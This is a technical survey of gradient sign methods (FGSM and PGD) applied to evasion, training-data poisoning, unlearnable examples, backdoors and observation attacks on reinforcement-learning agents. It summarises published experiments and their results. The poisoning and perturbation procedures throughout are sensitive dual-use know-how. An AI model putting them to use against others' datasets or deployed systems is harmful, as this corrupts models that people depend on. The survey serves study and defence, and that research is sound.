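# Gradient sign attacks on training data and on sequential decision-making

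## Background: the gradient sign step and the settings in which it is used

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes a small change to a machine-learning model's input that raises the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a way to produce adversarial examples with little computation. An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. The method moves every feature of the input (in an image, every pixel value) up or down by the same small amount, using the gradient of the model's loss to choose each direction.

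The first attacks to use the gradient sign step targeted trained classifiers. Other researchers have since used the same step, and procedures that repeat it many times, to attack training data and agents that make a long series of decisions, such as a program that plays a video game. The calculation changes little between these settings, but they differ in what the attacker can alter, when the attacker can alter it, and what counts as success.

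### The loss and its gradient

A neural network classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ, mostly weights. It takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns a probability for each class. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how far that output is from the correct label y. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training searches for parameters that minimize the total loss over the training data.

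That search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attacker who wants to change the input holds θ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to x instead. This gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one entry per feature, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, computes ∇ₓJ in a single pass.

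The attacker adds a perturbation η to the input. Some limit on η is necessary, since otherwise the attacker could simply swap in a different image. FGSM uses the ℓ∞ norm, written ‖η‖∞, which is the largest change to any single feature. The condition ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε therefore allows every feature to move, but none by more than ε, the perturbation budget. (Limits in other norms lead to steps of a different form.)

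For a small η, a linear approximation to the loss is

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y).

Only the last term depends on η. It is a sum of n products, each the change to one feature multiplied by the gradient entry for that feature, and the limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker can therefore maximise the products one at a time. The best choice for each is to spend the whole budget and to match the sign of the gradient entry, which gives

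η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. The step depends only on the sign of each entry, so a pixel with little effect on the loss changes by as much as one with a large effect. An attacker who wants a specific wrong class can replace y with that class and subtract the step, which lowers the loss for that class.

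### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at this formula through an argument about linear models. If a model's output is the weighted sum w · x, the sign step changes that output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals εmn for n features whose weights have average magnitude m. The change in the output therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

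A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. Suppose that every weight has magnitude 0.01 and that ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Changing one feature by ε then shifts the output by only about 0.0003, but changing all of them with the right signs shifts it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most contributions cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The two perturbations are equally large in the ℓ∞ norm, but the first has about 55 times the typical effect of the second, so random noise of the same size is a poor substitute for an attack.

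The example assumes that the magnitude of the weights stays constant as features are added, which training does not guarantee. The argument also concerns linear models, but neural networks are non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues responded to the second limitation by noting that designers deliberately choose components that behave almost linearly because this makes networks easier to train. They concluded that the vulnerability came mainly from excessive linearity, whereas earlier explanations had attributed it to extreme non-linearity.

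Later measurements count against that conclusion. If the explanation were right, a clean input and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different linear regions, and that there is markedly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM can still work under these conditions, because a step raises the loss as long as the gradient at the starting point stays reasonably accurate over the length of the step. This is a weaker condition than strict linearity, so the success of FGSM is poor evidence for the theory that produced it.

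### The original results

FGSM involves no approximation in logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single weighted sum. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss depends on the image only through the margin y(w · x + b), where b is a learned constant, and it rises whenever the margin falls. The perturbation that lowers the margin most therefore raises the loss most. This perturbation is −εy · sign(w), and it lowers every image's margin by ε‖w‖₁ (ε times the sum of the absolute weights). It depends on the image only through the label, so the attacker can use one fixed pattern for the whole dataset, adding it to images of one class and subtracting it from images of the other.

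Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The model misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the perturbed ones at ε = 0.25. They justified this large perturbation, a quarter of the brightness range, by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily.

Their best-known demonstration used a far smaller budget. They took a photograph of a panda and the image classifier GoogLeNet, and changed the network's classification with ε = 0.007. That value corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values to real numbers. The panda is a single picture, and the error rates over whole test sets carry more weight:

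| Model and data | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to many classes, a maxout network is a type of deep network, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The deep networks misclassified slightly fewer of the attacked inputs than the shallow model did, but with higher confidence in their errors.

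Because the step takes little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could use it for an early form of adversarial training. They weighted the losses on clean and FGSM examples equally, and recomputed the FGSM examples as the model changed. A larger maxout network trained this way misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% without adversarial training, but its average confidence on the ones it misclassified was still 81.4%.

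### Repeating the step

The gradient at the original input becomes a less reliable guide as the input moves away from it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, recomputed the gradient after each one, and clipped the result so that it stayed within ε of the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), the name now in general use. With t counting the steps, it is

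xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the size of one step and Π is the projection, which returns any input outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection moves any feature more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and took ten steps for a budget of eight levels. Mądry and colleagues also started from random points within the budget, to see whether different starts led to very different losses. PGD needs one gradient computation per step and usually reaches a higher loss than FGSM.

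### Who can change what, and when

Both procedures say how to compute a perturbation, and leave open where the attacker puts it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The settings that matter for the gradient sign step are these:

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | Intended result |
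|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input to a trained model | After training | An error on that input |
| Availability poisoning | Training data | Before or during training | Low accuracy on clean data in general |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | Before or during training | An error on one chosen input, or a few |
| Backdoor | Training data, and later the input | At both stages | Errors only on inputs that carry a planted trigger |
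| Observation attack | What an agent observes | While a trained agent acts | Lower total reward |

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, so it still handles clean inputs as usual, whereas a poisoning attack changes the parameters the model learns. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes availability poisoning as a contest between a poisoner and a victim. The poisoner perturbs the training data without knowing the victim's network architecture, initial weights or training routine. The victim then trains a new model from scratch on that data, and the lower the model's accuracy on clean data, the more successful the attack. The paper's examples of poisoners include social media companies that want to make scraped user photographs useless for training.

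Like poisoning, adversarial training feeds perturbed examples to a model that is still learning. Fowl and colleagues explain that the two differ in whether the perturbations change during training. Adversarial training recomputes them as the model changes, so the model has to classify correctly throughout a small region around each example. In poisoned data they stay fixed, so the model only has to fit those exact points.

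Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep the label that a human would give them, so the attack depends entirely on the perturbation. NIST notes that research on targeted poisoning mostly assumes this stricter setting, because an attacker who controls the labels could succeed just by inserting several mislabelled examples.

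A backdoor is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong output. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a particular sticker was present. Its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have noticed little wrong. The same test should reveal an availability attack. Gu and colleagues also distinguished their trigger from an evasion perturbation, for which the attacker has to find an existing weakness in an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger freely and trains the model to respond to it.

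### Access, surrogate models and transfer

FGSM needs the gradient of the victim's loss. An attacker with white-box access, i.e. full knowledge of the model, can compute it directly. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Intermediate cases, such as when the attacker knows the network design but not the weights, are called grey-box attacks.

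An attacker without white-box access can train a surrogate model for the same task, compute the perturbation on it, and use that perturbation against the victim model. This works only to the extent that perturbations transfer, meaning that those made to fool one model also fool another. Transfer is common but incomplete. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of FGSM examples made on their adversarially trained network, compared with 89.4% of those made from its own gradients. Kurakin and colleagues showed that perturbations can still transfer after images are printed and photographed. A phone application misclassified some of their printed images, although the attack had no access to the application's model.

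Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, examined evasion and poisoning in one framework and found that the same two factors mattered in both, the target model's intrinsic vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Poisoning depends on transfer even more than evasion does, because the victim's final model does not exist when the poisoner prepares the data, so the poisoner cannot obtain its gradient with any level of access. Fowl and colleagues therefore computed their perturbations on a fixed model that they had trained on clean data.

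### Agents that act over many steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. In the video game Pong, for example, the actions move a paddle, and the rewards reflect points won and lost. The agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) observed the last four screen images at 84 by 84 pixels each, for a total of 28,224 features, about nine times as many as in the worked example above.

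The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards from the present step onwards. Many algorithms discount later rewards, so that the return from time t is

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …,

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent's policy, π, is the function by which it chooses an action from what it observes. A policy may be deterministic, or it may assign a probability to each action. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows a given policy afterwards (the best possible policy, in the definition that Huang and colleagues use).

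A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every available action. Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods use two networks. The actor is the policy and outputs actions or their probabilities. The critic estimates the expected return, which helps train the actor. All these networks are differentiable functions of the observation, so an attacker can compute gradients through them as through a classifier. However, observations have no correct labels, so the attacker has to choose an objective to replace the classification loss.

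*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines an observation attack. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent an altered version ν(s), which must belong to a permitted set around s. The agent chooses its action from ν(s), but the next state depends on s and that action. For example, a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong satellite position may drive into a wall. The attack affects the car's true position only through the car's own actions. After a less serious mistake, the agent has to continue from the state its action led to, so one misleading observation can reduce its rewards at many later steps.

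## Poisoning a whole training set with small perturbations

An evasion attacker can check a perturbation immediately by feeding the altered input to the trained model. A poisoner's perturbation takes effect only through the victim's training run, and it has to cause errors on test images that the poisoner did not alter.

### The two-level problem

Suppose that the training set consists of images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and that the poisoner adds a perturbation ηᵢ to each image but leaves the labels alone. Fowl and colleagues write the goal of availability poisoning as a problem with two levels:

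maximise E[J(θ(η), x, y)] over η, subject to ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i,

where θ(η) minimises Σᵢ J(θ, xᵢ + ηᵢ, yᵢ) over θ.

The second line, the inner problem, is the victim's training run on the perturbed images. In the first line, the outer problem, the poisoner chooses perturbations so that the parameters that best fit the perturbed images do as badly as possible on clean ones. E is the average over clean images from the same source as the training data.

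To solve the problem by gradient ascent, the poisoner needs the derivative of the clean loss with respect to every pixel value in the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so there are about 154 million derivatives. Each one depends on how a pixel value affects the first parameter update, how that update affects the second, and so on to the end of training. Fowl and colleagues trained their victims for 100 passes through the data, or about 39,000 updates if each update uses 128 images. The poisoner would have to backpropagate through all of these updates for each step on the perturbations. Fowl and colleagues therefore call the problem intractable for neural networks.

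Simpler models are easier to poison in this way. For a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a single boundary, the inner problem has an exact solution, and early attacks relied on that solution. Attacks that followed only a few steps of training had little effect on deep networks. DeepConfuse, a method from 2019, trains a second network to generate the perturbations, which takes five to seven days of GPU time even for simple datasets.

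### An evasion attack on the training images

Fowl and colleagues sidestep the inner problem by putting their fixed model, trained on clean data, in the victim's place. With θ* as its parameters, they solve

maximise Σᵢ J(θ*, xᵢ + ηᵢ, yᵢ) over η, subject to ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i.

Because θ* does not depend on η, each term of the sum involves only one image, so the poisoner can perturb the images one at a time. This is an ordinary evasion attack with PGD, except that the poisoner then releases each perturbed image as training data under its original label. The noise is error-maximising because it raises the loss of the model used to craft it. The formula includes neither the victim's training nor the loss on clean test images, so the support for using it is entirely experimental.

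There is also a class-targeted version:

minimise Σᵢ J(θ*, xᵢ + ηᵢ, g(yᵢ)) over η, under the same limit.

Here g assigns a different wrong class to each true class, so all images of one class move towards the same wrong class. For CIFAR-10, g moves each class three places down the list of classes. Cat images move towards the frog class and frog images towards the truck class, but their released labels remain "cat" and "frog".

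The crafting model was a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, and each CIFAR-10 image received 250 PGD steps. (Poisons made with a single FGSM step also lowered accuracy, but by much less.) Fowl and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then trained new ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the poisoned data and measured their accuracy on clean images:

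| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted poisons, ε = 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted poisons, ε = 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted poisons, ε = 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted poisons, ε = 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

A CIFAR-10 model trained on images with random noise at a budget of 8/255 still reached 90.52% accuracy, so the size of the perturbations cannot explain the collapse. The poisons also transferred well to architectures that the poisoner had not used to craft them. Four such architectures, trained on the untargeted 8/255 poisons, reached between 6.11% and 10.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

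The untargeted figures need some caution because the poisons vary in strength with the attack's random starting point, and Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that they report one of their better poisoned datasets. The class-targeted attack is more stable, and on ImageNet it is far stronger. They suggest that an untargeted attack pushes images from many of the 1,000 classes into a few wrong ones, whereas a class-targeted attack gives each class its own target. The untargeted noise would then carry little information about the label, and the victim model would not learn to rely on it.

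### Why accuracy falls below chance

Random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes is right 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 6.25% means that the victim has learned something systematic and wrong. The victim fit the poisoned training set, classifying 99.99% of its images correctly, but it classified only 6.16% of the clean versions of those images correctly.

Fowl and colleagues attribute this to the features in the perturbations. PGD makes the crafting network classify a dog as a cat by adding faint features that the network uses to recognise cats. The poisoned image is still labelled "dog", so the victim learns to associate those cat features with dogs. It then classifies clean photographs of cats as dogs because they contain the same features. In the class-targeted experiments, the victims did confuse the classes in this pattern.

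A relabelling experiment provides stronger evidence. If the perturbed images contain useful features under the wrong labels, changing the labels to match those features should make the images useful for training. Fowl and colleagues replaced each original label with the class that the crafting network predicted for the perturbed image, so a dog perturbed towards "cat" became a training example for "cat". A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 78.98% accuracy on clean test images, or 75.69% when the labels were the crafting network's class probabilities.

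The new labels come from a network trained on clean data, so they might have passed on that network's knowledge regardless of what the images contained. To test this, Fowl and colleagues used the same crafting network to label pictures from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A network trained on these reached only 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the recovery came from the perturbed images themselves. They also removed every image of a cat from a relabelled class-targeted dataset. The victim could still recognise clean cats, although it had learned about them only from images of another class perturbed towards "cat".

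The poisons appear to involve features that small perturbations can easily create or destroy. When Fowl and colleagues crafted poisons on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which relies less on such features, the victim model's accuracy stayed at 81.79%.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, took the opposite approach and lowered the loss on each training image. They reasoned that an example with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, which leaves the victim with nothing to learn from it. Their problem also has two levels, but both minimise the same quantity:

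minimise over θ the sum Σᵢ min J(θ, xᵢ + ηᵢ, yᵢ), where the inner minimum is over ηᵢ with ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Since the two levels agree, the poisoner can alternate between them without following a complete training run. For CIFAR-10 the procedure is:

1. Train a new ResNet-18 for ten updates on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the network fixed and take 20 PGD steps of size ε/10 on the noise of each image, subtracting each step instead of adding it, so that the loss falls.
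3. Measure the network's error on the perturbed training set. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to the first step.

Huang and colleagues train the network only briefly between rounds because they found that the noise was ineffective otherwise. This is probably because a well-trained network already classifies the images from their real content, which leaves little loss for the noise to remove.

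In this sample-wise version, every image receives its own perturbation. In the class-wise version, all images of a class share one pattern, which the algorithm builds up by taking a step for each image of that class in turn. At ε = 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 19.93% accuracy on clean images after training on the sample-wise CIFAR-10 data and 16.42% after training on the class-wise data, compared with about 95% after training on clean data.

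Huang and colleagues also tried sample-wise error-maximising noise and reported that it did not stop the network from learning. Fowl and colleagues got conflicting results a few months later. They used 250 PGD steps where Huang and colleagues used 20, and they found that their poisons grew stronger with more steps. That probably explains part of the difference, though the two groups' procedures also differed in other ways.

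### Noise as a shortcut

Noise that raises the crafting model's loss and noise that lowers it can have the same effect on the victim, which has no access to that loss. The victim learns to predict the labels of the noisy images from anything in them that helps, including noise that differs consistently between classes. Error-minimising noise moves each dog image towards whatever the crafting network associates with dogs. Error-maximising noise moves it towards another class, and if most dog images move towards "cat", the added cat features identify the label "dog" just as reliably.

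The two kinds of noise should then have different effects on how the victim classifies clean images. With error-minimising noise, the victim finds few of the patterns it learned to rely on, so its accuracy is not far above chance. Error-maximising patterns resemble real features of the wrong class, which clean images do contain, so the victim makes systematic errors. The accuracies of about 20% for error-minimising noise and 6% for error-maximising noise fit this account.

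If the noise only has to be consistent within each class, making it should not require a gradient. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) drew one random pattern for each CIFAR-10 class and added it to every image of that class, with a budget of 8/255. Their victim's accuracy was 10.03%, whereas Fowl and colleagues' victim stayed above 90% when random noise was drawn separately for each image. Huang and colleagues obtained a similar result with class-wise random noise, but found that stopping training early, at around the fifteenth pass through the data, avoided most of the damage.

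A calculation with two classes of images and 3,072 random signs, one per feature, shows how such a faint pattern can be so easy to learn. The poisoner adds 8/255 times the signs to every image in the first class and subtracts it from every image in the second. Pixel values are assumed to run from 0 to 1 and, after the average image is subtracted, to vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. The poison then shifts each pixel by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

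A linear classifier can multiply each pixel by the pattern's sign at that pixel and add up the results. Most of the terms from the image's content cancel, leaving a total with mean zero and standard deviation √3,072 × 0.25, or about 13.9. The poison's terms all have the same sign within a class, so they add up to 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4, for one class and −96.4 for the other. The average totals for the two classes therefore lie about 7 standard deviations from zero, on opposite sides. If the totals followed a normal distribution, a threshold at zero would misclassify about two images in a trillion.

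The calculation overstates the separation because neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be bright or dark together, so their content cancels less dependably than that of independent pixels. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, carried out a version of the calculation on real images. They gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own random ±8/255 pattern, added it to every image in the class, and used the ten patterns as the weights of a linear classifier. It classified all but 37 of the 50,000 perturbed training images correctly. The idealised calculation would predict almost no errors, but the best linear model they could train on the clean images reached only 46.53% accuracy.

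Zhu and colleagues also proved that randomly patterned datasets are linearly separable (a linear model can classify every example correctly) with high probability if the images have enough features. Their bound is too loose to explain the CIFAR-10 result. With 50,000 images, ten classes and ε = 8/255, it guarantees a probability above zero only for images with at least roughly 250,000 features, about 80 times the number in a CIFAR-10 image.

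Optimised perturbations are also linearly separable by class, or nearly so. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained linear models to predict the labels of several poisoned datasets from the perturbations alone. The models fitted 100% of the error-minimising and class-targeted perturbations and 91.5% of the untargeted error-maximising ones, but only 49.9% of clean images. They concluded that the perturbations act as shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. The grass behind most photographs of cows is one example.

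Linear separability might have been a by-product of effective poisons rather than part of how they work. To test this, Yu and colleagues generated separable noise directly. They drew random points clustered around a different corner of a hypercube for each class, enlarged each coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels, and scaled the result down. This required no network or gradient and took under three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for either kind of optimised noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 13.54% test accuracy. The noise obeyed an ℓ2 limit instead of an ℓ∞ one, so the comparison with the other attacks is not exact, but the effect is far too large for that to matter much.

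The patches were essential. When Yu and colleagues assigned an independent value to each pixel, the noise was still separable, but a victim trained with random crops and flips kept a high accuracy. A shortcut therefore has to predict the label even after the victim processes the images.

### Where the shortcut explanation falls short

These experiments support the claim that separable noise, at least in a suitable form, is sufficient for poisoning. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed that it is not necessary, using autoregressive perturbations. A fixed rule for each class generates this noise by computing each pixel's value from those of its neighbours. A linear model could fit only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached a test accuracy of only 13.77%.

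That result rules out linear separability as a general explanation, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity, a looser criterion, may be better. A small two-layer convolutional network can tell the autoregressive patterns apart, so they are still simple features for the networks people use on images.

Their second objection concerns what the victim learns besides the shortcut. They took networks trained on poisoned data, kept all the layers except the last, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. If a network had learned only shortcuts, its other layers should be no more useful than those of an untrained network, which reached 35.97% in the same test. The results depended heavily on the type of poison:

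| Network's training data | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 35.97% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 34.09% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 39.56% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79% |
| Error-maximising noise | 69.99% |

The result for error-maximising noise agrees with the relabelling experiment. Those networks had learned real features but attached them to the wrong classes, and a new last layer could correct this. With class-wise random noise, the networks learned useful features early in training, then lost them as they came to rely on the noise. The figure in the table is from the best point in the run. The claim that networks learn nothing but shortcuts is close to true only for error-minimising noise.

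These results are weak evidence of how easily someone could exploit poisoned data in practice, because the test requires 5,000 clean labelled images. Fowl and colleagues trained a network on that many clean CIFAR-10 images alone and reached 82.30%, well above anything in the table.

More recently, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) objected in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that a linear shortcut alone would not explain why poisoning harms deep networks so much more than linear classifiers. Linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data still score over 30% on clean images, whereas deep networks can fall to 10%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a linear model gets only about half the images right without poisoning and so has less accuracy to lose. But they also tested networks of increasing depth and found that the loss of accuracy grew with depth.

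Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation based on mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. They compare the features a network computes from clean images with those it computes from poisoned versions. In a linear classifier the features are the pixels, which a small ε keeps close to their original values, but a deep network can amplify the perturbation from layer to layer until the two sets of features have much less in common. Across nine kinds of poison and random noise, larger drops in mutual information tended to go with larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

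They then designed perturbations to reduce the mutual information. Because mutual information is hard to optimise directly, they relied on a proof that, under certain assumptions, reducing the spread of poisoned features within each class lowers an upper bound on it. Their method makes the features of same-class images as similar as possible while keeping the classes apart, and it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not separate the new explanation from the old one very cleanly, because noise that gathers each class into a tight cluster also gives the victim model an effective shortcut.

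In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) studied the training process instead. For each layer of a network, they measured the largest change in training loss that a small shift in that layer's parameters could cause. The values were lower in networks trained on most kinds of unlearnable data than in those trained on clean data, and they fell further during training. Low values mean that the loss is flat around the current parameters, so an update changes it very little. This resembles the original idea that the victim has nothing to learn. However, a network that has quickly fitted an easy pattern could also end up in a flat region, so the shortcut account remains possible here too.

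The exception in their measurements was the error-maximising noise of Fowl and colleagues, which severely reduced accuracy without producing the same flatness. Ye and colleagues therefore class it as a conventional poisoning attack. Together with the last-layer experiment, this suggests that error-minimising noise mostly keeps the victim model from learning useful features, while error-maximising noise lets the model learn them but associate them with the wrong labels, even though both kinds of noise supply patterns that predict the training labels.

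### Poisoning only part of the data

All the results so far assume that the poisoner perturbs the entire training set. With even a modest share of clean images, the victim's accuracy recovers almost completely. Fowl and colleagues compared victims trained on a mixture of clean data and error-maximising poisons at 8/255 with victims trained on the clean part alone:

| Share poisoned | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, mixture | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, mixture |
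|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 80% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 20% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

A victim model trained on CIFAR-10 reaches 85% accuracy when 90% of the images are poisoned and 6% when all of them are. This is probably because no shortcut works for the clean images, so the model has to learn real features to fit them. The effect severely limits a poisoner who wants to damage someone else's model. Poisoned images do little harm when mixed with clean ones, and they help slightly when clean data are scarce. Error-minimising noise behaves similarly. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Huang and colleagues measured 86.85% accuracy after training on the mixture and 84.30% after training on the clean part alone.

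The outcome is different when the poisoner controls every example of a class. Huang and colleagues added noise to all the training images of birds in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. The victim misclassified most clean images of birds but handled the other classes normally. Yu and colleagues tested this with one, three and five poisoned classes, using both error-minimising and synthetic noise. Accuracy was at most 3.1% on the poisoned classes and at least 93.2% on the clean ones. The victim's accuracy on a class therefore depends more on whether it has clean examples of that class than on the overall proportion of poisoned data.

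A network can classify clean images accurately and still have learned the noise. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained networks on data partly poisoned with class-wise noise, then added one class's pattern to test images from other classes. When only 20% of the training data carried error-maximising noise, the pattern acted as a backdoor trigger, and predictions for more than 75% of those images switched to the pattern's class. Error-minimising and random noise had a comparable effect only when at least 80% of the training data carried them.

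### Poisoning as data protection

Most of this research presents poisoning as a way to protect data. Yu and colleagues cite a private company that collected more than three billion face images for a commercial recognition system without asking the people in them. Someone who cannot prevent such collection might still add noise to their photographs before posting them. Papers with this motive often call the poisoner the "defender" and anyone who tries to learn from the data the "attacker". The usual name for the perturbed data, "unlearnable examples", comes from Huang and colleagues.

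Partial poisoning is less of a problem for users who only want to make their own photographs useless for training, because they do not need to damage the rest of the model and a person's face can be a class of its own. Huang and colleagues simulated this with WebFace, a dataset of 10,575 people, of whom 50 wanted protection. They computed the noise from a separate set of 100 celebrities, since an ordinary user would have no access to the full training set. The resulting model recognised clean photographs of the protected people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the rate for protected people to 8% with class-targeted noise, although they crafted it on a network already trained on WebFace. Yu and colleagues achieved 13.6% with synthetic noise.

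The experiment assumes that the collector has no clean photographs of the protected people to train on. This assumption would not hold for anyone with years of unprotected pictures online.

Protection is also weaker against face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Such a system needs good general features for faces, which it can learn from other people's photographs. Huang and colleagues found that verification still worked well on the 50 people when only they had protected their photographs. It failed only when all of WebFace carried the noise, which lowered a standard score from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

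The collector may also want to train a model for tasks other than classification. Ye and colleagues tested several kinds of unlearnable data on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. The noise had very little effect on a single network trained to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate depth and divide images into segments. Most methods make noise that predicts an image's class, but such noise doesn't help a network estimate the depth at each point. Ye and colleagues also suspect that conflicts between the tasks make the noise less effective.

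The user chooses the noise once, but the collector can keep the images and wait for better training methods. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues consider this a basic argument against relying on poisons for privacy, and adversarial training already restores much of the lost accuracy. One response has been to look for noise with a firmer theoretical basis. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) uses the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. A model adversarially trained on its examples still reached 74.5% accuracy, which the paper reports as 21.5% below training on the original data. The paper calls such a model largely unusable, but it might be good enough for a collector who only needs to recognise most of the images.

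## Attacking a trained policy one observation at a time

Someone attacking a trained policy can test each perturbation on the finished network, as an evasion attacker can. However, the agent receives a new observation at every time step, so the attacker has to compute a new perturbation each time.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on reinforcement learning agents: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The gradient sign step suits observations particularly well because an attacker can compute gradients through the policy but usually not through the environment.

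### Replacing the missing label

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang and colleagues use the policy's own choice in place of the correct label that FGSM needs. Let a* be the action to which the policy gives the highest probability when it receives the clean observation x. The loss is the cross-entropy that would apply if a* were the correct label:

J(θ, x, a*) = −log π(a* | x).

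The perturbation is again η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), and the attacker holds a* fixed while computing the gradient. Raising this loss makes the policy less likely to take the action it would otherwise prefer. Researchers had already used the same substitution to attack image classifiers without knowing the true labels.

The formula works directly for a policy that assigns a probability to each action, but not for a DQN, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value. As probabilities, a DQN's output is 1 for that action and 0 for all the others. A tiny change to a pixel shifts the Q-values slightly but almost never changes which one is highest, so the gradient of this output is zero for almost every input, and FGSM would leave the frame unchanged.

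Huang and colleagues therefore pass the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that vary smoothly:

p(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(x, b)).

They use the softmax only to compute the perturbation. The agent they attack still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

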